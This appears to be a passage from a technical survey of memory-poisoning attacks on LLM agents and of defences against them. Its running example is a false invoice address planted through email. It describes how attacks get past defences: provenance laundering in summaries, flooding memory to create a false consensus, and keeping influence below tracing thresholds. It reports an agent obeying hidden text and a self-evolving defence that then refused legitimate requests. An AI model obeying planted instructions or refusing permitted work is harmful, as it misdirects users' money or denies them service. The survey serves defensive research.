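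Digital signatures can protect these labels from later changes. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each record with its writer's key and adds it to a log that reveals any tampering. Writing a record this way takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved records takes about 0.7, both negligible next to a call to a language model.

Signatures alone do little against the attacker assumed here. In scripted tests, they stopped records written by an outsider without a registered key, but not poisoned records that the agent saved itself, including a summary it wrote from a hostile document. The office assistant would likewise sign the false invoice preference with its own valid key.

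### Carrying the label into summaries

Source labels are easy to lose when a model rewrites memory. Xu and colleagues call it *provenance laundering* when a summary keeps the attacker's request but presents it as the user's history or an established procedure. In their AgentDojo tests, this happened to 96% to 100% of the poisoned memories, depending on the model. With one small model, the attack succeeded in only 8% of cases even though 99% of the memories had lost their source, so a low success rate today doesn't mean that the stored records are safe.

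The remedy is to give a derived record the lowest trust level of its inputs:

trust(derived record) = min(trust of each input)

Under this rule, the earlier summary that combined the user's PDF preference with the address from the email becomes entirely external. PPMF instead labels each claim separately, so the PDF preference keeps its higher trust. Only an event that the platform records, such as the user confirming that address for invoices, can raise a claim's level.

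The system also has to determine which inputs influenced a new record. The simplest method is to count everything in the context, but this spreads the lowest label quickly. If 20% of records are labeled external and the agent has five randomly chosen records in context when it writes, the chance that at least one is external is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Each new record that inherits the label raises that chance for the next, until almost all of memory has the lowest label.

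Ouyang and Hou also test a more selective method, in which a second model scores each input's influence from 0 to 1. The new record inherits the riskiest label among the inputs that score above a threshold. This reduces unnecessary warnings but can lose the label over several rewrites. In one of their scripted schedules, the influence score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, reaching 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite, and the system then treats the record as trusted by default. A threshold that works for one summary may be too high for a summary of summaries.

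### Using trust in ranking

A designer can also use the label to rank records, for example by multiplying similarity by trust:

score = similarity × trust

In the earlier request to send an invoice to Harbour Dental, the false record had the highest embedding similarity, 0.80. Suppose external records have a trust of 0.3 and the user's statements 0.9. Multiplying similarity by trust gives the false record a score of 0.24, the true contact 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the note about PDFs 0.36, so the false record falls from first place to last.

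But the same formula ranks useful outside information too low. A supplier's genuine phone number from an email would score only 0.27 even with a similarity of 0.90, which puts it below the barely relevant note about PDFs. Karunanidhi's worst-case test, in which all the useful evidence came from untrusted sources, showed how much harm this can do. It is safer to use trust only to choose between records that answer the same question.

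Stored judgements about records can improve ordinary work too. *MemGuard* (2026) keeps a verifier's assessments of past tasks with the records and uses them in retrieval, merging and archiving. It outperformed the strongest earlier memory method tested in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on web tasks in WebArena. The assessments cover how well a task went, not who supplied the information, so a task that misdirected an invoice could still be rated well.

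### When a model assigns the trust score

The defence in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) calculates trust from a record's content instead of its source. An LLM rates whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, and the system checks for known poisoning phrases and compares the answer with the correct one when that is available. These checks produce a trust score from 0 to 1. The system stores only records with a high enough score, lowers the score as a record ages, and excludes records below a threshold from later searches. It ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

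The threshold was hard to set. With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidate records scored 0.4 or less, so the system rejected every one, including the harmless ones, and memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 candidates with scores between 0.28 and 0.40 and accepted 82 with a perfect score, of which 54 were poisoned and 28 were legitimate. No threshold between 0.4 and 1 would have changed these results, because no record scored in that range.

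Age didn't help either, because the true and poisoned records both started at 1.0 and lowering scores by age alone would penalise both equally. In the same study's earlier test, however, a few relevant correct records cut attack success sharply without any trust score. Sunil and colleagues conclude that their defence filters for the model's confidence rather than for safety, and suggest checking high-scoring records against a database that the attacker can't change.

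### Checking the source before an action

Even if a poisoned record reaches the context, software can check its source before the agent acts. PPMF requires more trust for riskier actions.

| Type of action | Minimum trust level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading information | external | telling the user what an email said |
| Navigating | user history | opening the page for a saved workflow |
| Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password | user-confirmed | sending an invoice |

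The check has to link each detail of the action to the record that supplied it. When the assistant proposes sending an invoice, PPMF looks for a record identifier attached to the address. If there is none, it compares the address with those in the records' metadata. If several records match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. The user's confirmed preference for PDFs therefore can't authorise the false address. This step uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so persuasive wording in an email can't create an exception.

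In a set of 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, with Qwen2.5-14B writing the memories, attacks succeeded 93% of the time without a defence. PPMF blocked all 30 and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. Tests of its separate parts show why it needs both labels and a check:

- The check without reliable labels blocked every attack, but also every legitimate action.
- Source descriptions in the memory text, with no check before the action, left attack success at 97% to 100% on two smaller models. Kwon likewise found that naming a source often has little effect on a model.
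- Filtering by source after an ordinary summary made no difference, because the summary had already lost the source.

Asking an LLM to infer a memory's source from its text could not replace recording the source. In a separate test, a strict version of this approach blocked every legitimate task, while a lenient version let through 98% of attacks.

Every legitimate action in the test already had a recorded confirmation, so the test doesn't measure how often a real user would have to provide one. The system also has to find that confirmation. With 20 distracting records in memory, legitimate actions succeeded 79% of the time when the search returned ten records and 99% when it returned 20. This conflicts with the earlier advice to retrieve as few records as possible. A designer could avoid the conflict by having the check look up confirmations directly, without putting them in the model's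 context.

When a check fails, the system can still try to finish the task. Ouyang and Hou's design can ask the user, remove the untrusted text and try again, or replace only the suspicious value with one from a trusted source. They compared these responses on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, using an agent set up to trust tool results. Without a defence, all six attacks succeeded. Every version of their check stopped all six, but the agent completed only two of the six user tasks when the check refused outright. Replacing the value let it complete four, with four blocked calls. Removing the text and trying again also let it complete four, but with 31 blocked calls, because the model kept repeating the attacker's request.

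For the office assistant, replacement would mean swapping the false address for the one in the accounting system. The benchmark's correct answers served as that trusted source, and a real system would need its own. Another test used 13 legitimate actions with both trusted and untrusted text in context. Checking each value separately let nine of them complete and blocked every value the attacker supplied. Blocking the whole action whenever the context contained untrusted text let none complete.

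Most of these tests used scripted agents or only a few cases. In a live test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent acted on a poisoned summary in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none of 20 with it. With so few trials, the true rate with the defence could plausibly still be as high as 16%.

### Comparing several memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a memory that disagrees with the others. The agent retrieves several related memories, and the model explains separately how each one bears on the request. The system reduces each explanation to a short chain of reasoning and measures how far it departs from the others. If a chain departs too far, the system leaves out that memory and saves the faulty chain as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a close match.

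The version of *A-MemGuard* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports that this reduced attack success by over 95% with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The reduction was over 97% for records planted directly in a medical agent's memory, compared with over 60% for indirect attacks, in which the agent saves the hostile content itself. The invoice email is more like the indirect attacks.

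Like the consistency checks described earlier, this works only if memory already contains the right answer, ideally several times. If the user has never given an address, there is no consensus to compare a false one with. *MemForm*'s adaptation of A-MemGuard skips the comparison when there is only one record.

Wei and colleagues assume that only a small share of memory is malicious. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), their defence fails against an attack that floods memory with consistent false records until they become the consensus. The assistant's own copies of the false invoice address could have the same effect, and the system might then save the user's correction as an error to avoid.

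The comparison also requires the model to generate at least one extra explanation for each retrieved record. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) add in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the comparison doesn't suit memories of plain facts, which don't provide comparable chains of reasoning.

### Combining a saving policy with a retrieval screen

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, uses an LLM to judge records when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. Its basic saving policy asks only whether a record will be useful. The middle policy scores several properties from 0 to 1 and combines them:

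usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves a record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

In the invoice example, these values let the system save an essential preference even when its trust score is zero, because its usefulness is 0.6 and its risk is only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A preference can't reach the risk limit even if its origin is completely unknown, and contact details have lower risk scores than preferences. This policy saved at least 70% of poisoned records on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

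The strict policy uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects a record outright if the LLM judges it too likely to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. Otherwise, it weighs factors such as the record's source, whether anyone can verify it, and whether it contradicts other memories. A second LLM looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. At retrieval, a separate screen removes records that are irrelevant, conflict with trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

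Torres and colleagues tested 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems and four models. In one scenario, similar to the invoice email, a message falsely claims that a colleague's email address has changed. Without a defence, agents saved about 98% of the poisoned records, and activation averaged about 60%. The strict policy reduced the share saved to an average of 15% on three models, but Llama 3.1 8B still saved 77%. Adding the retrieval screen brought average overall attack success below 12% on those three models and to 20% on Llama.

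The defence only slightly reduced performance on ordinary work. On the A-MEM memory system, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models under the stricter settings. The test included changed meeting times and contact details, so the small drop wasn't measured only on facts that stay the same. But the attackers didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

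Fixed rules can cover gaps in such scores. *MemSentry* (2026) combines a risk score with mandatory rules that the score can't override, and considers which parts of the agent a memory could influence. A rule barring outside emails from setting a payment address would stop the false preference no matter how useful an LLM considered it.

### How labels can fail

A label records where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Chen and colleagues found that labelling records by origin helped one model but led another to copy more false answers. The user can also believe the invoice email and confirm the new address, which gives the false claim the highest level a user can grant. Xu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this kind of deception. Showing the address currently on file in the confirmation step can make such deception less likely to succeed.

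A trusted tool can also repeat an untrusted claim. If the assistant copies the false address into a calendar entry and reads it back a week later, the calendar is trusted, but the address still came from the attacker. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck compared three ways of handling such cases on three models.

| Rule | Attacks through the agent's own summary | Attacks repeated by a trusted tool | Legitimate actions allowed when derivation is unclear |
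|---|---|---|---|
| Trace derivation, and trust the record if unclear | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Trace derivation, and distrust the record if unclear | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Keep the label of the channel where the content first arrived | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results favour keeping the original channel as the label, as Louck's design does. PPMF similarly gives a tool's output the lowest trust level of any data the tool has read. In practice, the calendar would have to store the label with the entry, or the assistant would have to treat anything it reads from the calendar as untrusted.

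Attackers can also target the tracing itself. Ouyang and Hou found three ways around their default settings: getting the agent to save a record without noting its source, keeping the hostile text's measured influence below the threshold, and passing the claim through many summaries. Stricter settings blocked all three, but they also blocked one of four legitimate workflows, the one in which the agent acted on a reminder that the user had saved directly.

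When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance labels, no attacks succeeded, but legitimate actions succeeded only 81% of the time. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 9% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated the risk of 10% of actions, 11% of attacks succeeded. The labels and confirmations therefore need as much protection as the actions they control.

A check before restricted actions also can't prevent harm that occurs without one. The companies in Microsoft's investigation wanted assistants to remember them as trusted sources. An assistant could follow such a record when recommending a product, and the check wouldn't apply because a recommendation counts only as providing information. Showing the record's source beside the recommendation would at least let the user judge the recommendation.

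### What these defences cost without an attack

Most of an agent's work involves no attacker, so false alarms matter. In *The Price of Safety* (September 2026), Bhowmik tested four simple defences on five long conversations with 255 questions, running each condition three times. The agent's model, memory system and questions stayed the same throughout.

| Defence | Interventions | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
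|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases | none | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Source check when saving | none | +0.8 points | 0% |
| LLM check of each conversation turn | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| LLM check of each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four together | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

None of these increases is good evidence of a benefit. The phrase filter and source check never intervened, so their changes are random variation. Blocking a turn also changes what the system extracts from later turns, and accuracy on a single conversation could change by nine points even when nothing was blocked. The test could also have missed small losses. The source check did no measured harm, but this is weak evidence about provenance because the conversations didn't record origins and the system treated every turn as the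 user's.

Average accuracy also didn't reflect many of the retrieval check's mistakes. The check withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 removals, a reviewer found only two justified by the memory's content. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, though only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The LLM received neither the question nor the conversation the memory came from, and it judged the memory again at every retrieval, so it could repeat the same mistake. Bhowmik suggests providing that context but didn't test whether it helps.

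Defenses may reduce task success more for agents that use tools. Bhowmik cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms reduced GPT-4o's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. *The Price of Safety* didn't test checks that run before an agent acts.

### Matching the check to the possible harm

A designer can decide when to interrupt the user by comparing the cost of asking with the expected cost of a mistake. Asking is worthwhile if:

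probability that the record is wrong × cost of acting on it > cost of asking

Suppose asking the user a question takes 50 cents' worth of their time. If a misdirected invoice would cost $2,000, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a false address is above 0.025%. If a wrong font costs $1 to fix, the chance of a wrong font would have to be above 50%. An "external" label is therefore reason enough to ask about a payment address but not about a font.

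Whether the user can undo the action also matters. If the assistant answers a question wrongly, the user can correct it in the next message. But an invoice sent to a stranger has already exposed the customer's details, and a deleted file may be gone for good. It makes sense to let the assistant recall outside information freely, with the source visible, and require confirmation before actions that are hard to undo.

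This also concentrates false alarms where an interruption is worthwhile. If the assistant retrieved five memories in each of ten sessions a week, Bhowmik's retrieval check would wrongly remove about one a week at its measured rate of 2.2%. A check before sending invoices would interrupt the user once for each new address, because a confirmed address needs no further approval. The confirmation should cover only that customer and purpose, and it could expire or have a maximum amount.

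Changes to trusted information need the same protection as payments. If the assistant could update the accounting system from an email without asking, the attacker's address would become the trusted value used in later checks.

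## Removing a poisoned record and everything derived from it

Deleting the false preference may not stop invoices from going to a stranger. By the time the user notices the problem, the assistant may have copied the stranger's address into summaries, notes and procedures, and each copy can redirect invoices without the original. In the formula, deleting the original ends its own contribution but leaves D, the sessions affected through derived records.

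### What still acts after the original is gone

A *derivation graph* links each record to the texts and records it came from. The office assistant's graph might look like this two months after the email:

```
Email from a stranger
└─ 1  False preference: send invoices to the new address
   ├─ 2  Summary: send invoices as PDFs to the new address
   │  │     (also from the user's remark about PDFs)
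   │  ├─ 4  Procedure for month-end billing
   │  └─ 5  Copy of the summary in the team's shared store
   └─ 3  Note on the March invoice to Harbour Dental
      └─ 6  Note: Harbour Dental pays within 30 days
            (also from a bank statement)
```

Suppose the user deletes record 1. Records 2, 3 and 4 still give the assistant the false address, and record 5 gives it to colleagues' assistants. If records 1 to 4 each have an independent 40% chance of entering the context for an invoice, the chance that at least one enters is 87% before the deletion (1 − 0.6⁴) and 78% afterwards (1 − 0.6³). The email is also still in the inbox, so the assistant could read it again and write the same preference. Record 6 is a descendant too, but it is true and the bank statement supports it, so a good repair would keep it.

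Some copies are outside the memory store. Lin and colleagues point out that unfinished plans and cached working state can still contain information from a record after the system has deleted it.

Existing memory systems mostly leave derived records in place. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, by deleting, correcting or invalidating source records. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items remained usable, and more than 92% of later actions still relied on invalidated information.

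### How much removing the descendants helps

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared removing only harmful sources with removing their descendants as well. The agent attempted 50 command-line tasks in each of five rounds. After each round, it wrote reusable skills with its earlier ones in context. Its success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% as the collection grew to 179 skills.

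Removing the eight harmful source skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since the peak. Removing all their descendants as well recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two more, for merging and rebasing. Removing the original left both in place, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

These skills were faulty rather than planted, and with only 50 tasks, the 95% interval around each round's result is about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues conclude that no later removal could recover the remaining 5.6 points, but this shortfall may have several causes. They count every skill written with a harmful one in context as its descendant, so the full removal may also have discarded useful skills. Testing skills before storing them worked much better than either repair, with a success rate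 of 72% after five rounds.

### A repair procedure

1. Stop new writes. Make the memory read-only, pause scheduled merging and deletion, and save a copy of the current state. Otherwise, a routine summary could copy the false address again, or an expiry rule could delete the evidence. The assistant can still answer questions, but it should not send invoices. The switch has to be outside the agent's control.

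2. Find the entry point. Start with a misdirected invoice, look up which records were in context, and follow them back to the email. This requires a log of retrievals, source labels, and the original email or a reference to it. Searching for the address alone would miss a procedure that tells the assistant to "use the new billing contact".

3. Trace the descendants, including those in shared stores and files. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows recorded links, such as "derived from" or "cites", and ignores mere order in time. Most of what the assistant did after reading the email had nothing to do with it. The system must have saved these links when it wrote the records, because missing links let contaminated records escape the search.

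4. Quarantine the whole set. Move the suspect records to a place that the agent can't search but an investigator can read. Zhao and colleagues withdraw every descendant before repairing any of them, so that the agent can't use a contaminated record in the meantime.

5. Restore an earlier version of the memory, or rebuild the affected records from clean sources. The first option needs saved versions and the second needs the original material.

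6. Test the contents and the behaviour. Search the store for the address and rewordings of it, then give the assistant invoice tasks in fresh sessions with dummy accounts. Repeat this after the next scheduled summary, and check that the assistant still remembers the PDF preference. AfterDeleteBench, a test that Lin and colleagues describe, compares an agent whose record was deleted with one that never had it. The comparison distinguishes what the agent still remembers from what it would have produced anyway.

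None of these steps recalls an invoice. The firm still has to contact the customers and ask them to ignore it.

### Rolling back or rebuilding

The simplest repair is *rollback*, which returns the whole memory to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete snapshot every time the agent writes to memory. The user can describe the version they want in ordinary language, and the system finds the matching snapshot and restricts all later searches to it. This removes every descendant of the poisoned record within the snapshot's scope, even if nobody recorded how the records are related.

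Rollback also removes everything the assistant has learned since the attack. If the email arrived in March and the user notices it in May, the assistant loses two months of genuine preferences and corrections. Rollback therefore suits attacks that the user discovers quickly.

Rebuilding keeps more, but only where enough clean material remains. In the tool-use tests by Zhao and colleagues, their method rebuilt and validated 22% to 45% of the descendants it marked as repairable. In a second set of tests with longer tasks, the figure was only 5% after a deletion, because most of those records couldn't be produced without the deleted source. The assistant could rebuild record 2 as "The user wants invoices as PDFs", but it would have no basis for rebuilding a note about the March invoice's address. All these results assume complete derivation links.

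Wang and colleagues compared several repair methods on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, and identified the faulty records for every method. Their own method traces the steps those records affected and repeats only the ones needed for a new answer.

| Repair | Request now answered correctly | Wrong again when repeated | Good records kept | LLM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace links and repeat selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
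| Trace links and repeat nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |
| Let an LLM decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved record | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |

The third column covers only the cases that the repair initially fixed. More than a quarter of the successful selective repairs failed when the user's request was repeated, so one correct answer is poor evidence of a clean memory. Outdated records caused many of these failures, and 78% of their repairs failed on repetition. In another 50 cases based on poisoned records, the method fixed 68%, and only 6% of those fixes failed on repetition.

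The method keeps a derived record if it can trace any part of it to a trusted source. In the benchmark, 141 of 143 derived records passed this check, and the method quarantined none. For the office assistant, this rule would keep record 2, including the false address, because the user did ask for PDFs. A safer check would treat each claim separately, as PPMF's labels do.

### Repairs that remove good memories

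An agent can also try to repair its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested this in *MemSecBench* in July 2026, on 310 cases in 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Once the poison was in memory, they asked the agent to compare its memory with authoritative files and to correct or delete only what was confirmed to be unsafe. The prompt didn't identify the poisoned record.

Averaged over the combinations, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about three cases in ten, they dealt with the poison but lost at least one required good memory. A team that checked the repair only by searching for the false address would count those cases as successes.

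The next table shows how often each combination did both.

| Memory system | OpenClaw: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw: MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw: GPT-5.5 | Hermes: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes: MiniMax-M3 | Hermes: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 46% | 70% | 88% | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| Mem0 with linked entities | 39% | 56% | 87% | 32% | 55% | 35% |
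| A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% | 21% | 49% | 24% |

A-MEM had the highest repair rates on OpenClaw but the lowest of any system on Hermes with two of the three models, so the memory system alone doesn't determine how well repair works. Changing the memory system can also make repair much easier without making attacks much less likely to succeed. Replacing OpenClaw's built-in memory with A-MEM on DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the repair rate from 46% to 88%, but the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell only from 59% to 56%.

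Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and their LLM judge agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The repair also started from the memory's state right after the poisoning, before the agent had acted on the poisoned memory. An office assistant's memory would probably be harder to clean after two months of copied addresses.

Correcting a record is sometimes better than deleting it. In the benchmark's opening example, a supplier's document describes a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the end date and uses it in July. Restoring the date would have prevented the error and kept an accurate record of what the document said.

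### What a repairable system has to keep

Repair depends on information that a designer might otherwise discard to save space or protect privacy.

| What the system keeps | What it makes possible | Cost or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of memory | rollback | storage, and copies of data the user has deleted |
| Original emails and conversations | finding the entry point, rebuilding summaries | personal data, and the attacker's text |
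| Source labels and derivation links | tracing descendants | may reveal who supplied information, even without the text |
| Log of retrieved records | linking a bad action to a record | a detailed history of the user's work |

Storage grows quickly if every write creates a full copy of the memory. Suppose the office assistant writes 5,000 records of one kilobyte each. The final memory takes up 5 megabytes, but the 5,000 snapshots take up about 12.5 gigabytes without compression. Daily snapshots with a log of the changes in between would need far less storage, but restoring the memory to an exact moment would take longer.

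Rollback's conflict with privacy is harder to solve. If the firm deletes a phone number in April at a customer's request, rolling back to a March snapshot restores it. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to respect every deletion and access restriction made since the snapshot. The system can keep a list of deleted record identifiers, without the deleted text, and delete those records again after each rollback. Quarantined records also need a deletion date so that they aren't kept indefinitely.

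An agent can also lose less in a clean-up if each summary covers fewer conversation turns. Lin and colleagues' system, LinEra, counts everything the model could see when writing a record as a source of that record. When the researchers deleted 1% of conversation turns and everything derived from them, the agent lost 73.0% of its derived memories if it had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had summarised four turns at a time. An answer-quality score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Designers who expect to delete records should prefer the shorter summaries, even though they are less compact.

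### Fading suspicious records instead of deleting them

A system without derivation links can try to recognise poisoned records by how they behave in a search. DREAM, the design in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (October 2026), adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and calculates a stability score R. It treats a record as suspicious if:

R < μ − η × σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and η sets how unusual a record must be. The search multiplies each record's similarity by a weight from 0 to 1, which DREAM lowers step by step for suspicious records and raises for stable, useful ones. DREAM doesn't permanently delete anything, so a mistake is reversible, but lowering a record's weight doesn't satisfy a request to erase personal data.

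The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini. The trigger attacks rely on a phrase chosen in advance, and the query attacks use MINJA, which works through ordinary requests.

| Agent and attack | Attack success without / with DREAM | Accuracy without / with DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, trigger | 100% / 2.1% | 70.8% / 85.0% |
| General questions, trigger | 60.0% / 0% | 26.2% / 61.2% |
| Medical records, queries | 90.7% / 1.6% | 69.5% / 77.0% |
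| General questions, queries | 90.8% / 12.0% | 28.5% / 58.4% |

DREAM also used 53% less time and 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard for ten queries. It wasn't the best defence in every test. In the last row, an LLM that audited the memories stopped all the attacks, but accuracy was lower, at 52.5%.

The design assumes that only a small fraction of records are malicious. Suppose all poisoned records have one score and all clean records a higher one. If p is the poisoned share, the rule detects the poisoned records only when √((1 − p)/p) is greater than the threshold η. With η = 2, detection fails once p reaches 20%, because the poisoned records have lowered the average. DREAM still had the lowest attack success among the tested defences with 64 poisoned records, but that count doesn't show what share of memory was poisoned. The assistant's own copies of a false address could raise the poisoned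 share enough to break the design's assumption, as they could A-MemGuard's.

A record's past usefulness also slows its decay. With the settings that worked best for the medical agent, a record with a suspicion score of 0.5 keeps 9% of its weight after one round if it has no history of usefulness, and 79% if its usefulness score is 0.9. Misdirected invoices that count as successes would therefore protect the false preference, as they would under the history-based deletion rule.

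### When the lesson from an attack is harmful

If the assistant saves a lesson about what went wrong after a cleanup, that lesson can itself do damage, as Noor and Jiang showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026). They tested Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which examines an agent's harmful actions, writes a security rule after each one and applies the rule in later tasks.

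In the attack, hidden text told the agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified this as harmful. But the rule it wrote often treated membership changes in general as unsafe, instead of only those prompted by untrusted text. The agent then refused legitimate requests to add or invite people. Its success on these tasks fell from 100% (50 of 50) to 36% (18 of 50) after a single attack, and it refused at least one such request in each of the ten poisoned runs. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED continued to block the original attack, so testing security alone would not have revealed the problem.

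The rule stayed in memory, and success on legitimate requests recovered only to about 60–65% as the agent did more ordinary work. The same problem can arise without an attacker, because SED sometimes judged a legitimate action to be harmful and learned from that mistake.

Noor and Jiang tested two fixes in a separate set of runs, where success after the attack was 52%. Showing the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request raised success to 82%. Testing each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests, and narrowing the rule if it blocked them, raised success to 88%. On a second model, the first fix worked better than the second, at 72% compared with 60%. Even when a rule was worded correctly, the agent still refused some requests because it applied the rule too cautiously.

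The study covers one defence and mainly one kind of task, and the attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden text. Three other current models resisted it, so SED had no successful attacks to learn from. A team repairing a poisoned memory, however, has just had a successful attack, so SED would have one to learn from.

For the office assistant, a rule such as "never change an invoice address" would block the user's own corrections as well as the next attack. A better rule is "Do not change an invoice address because of an email; ask the user", which blocks the attack but still lets the user make corrections. Before storing the rule, the team should test it on genuine address changes as well as on the original attack. The team should also link the rule to the incident in the derivation graph, so that if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, they can find the rule by tracing the incident's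 descendants.
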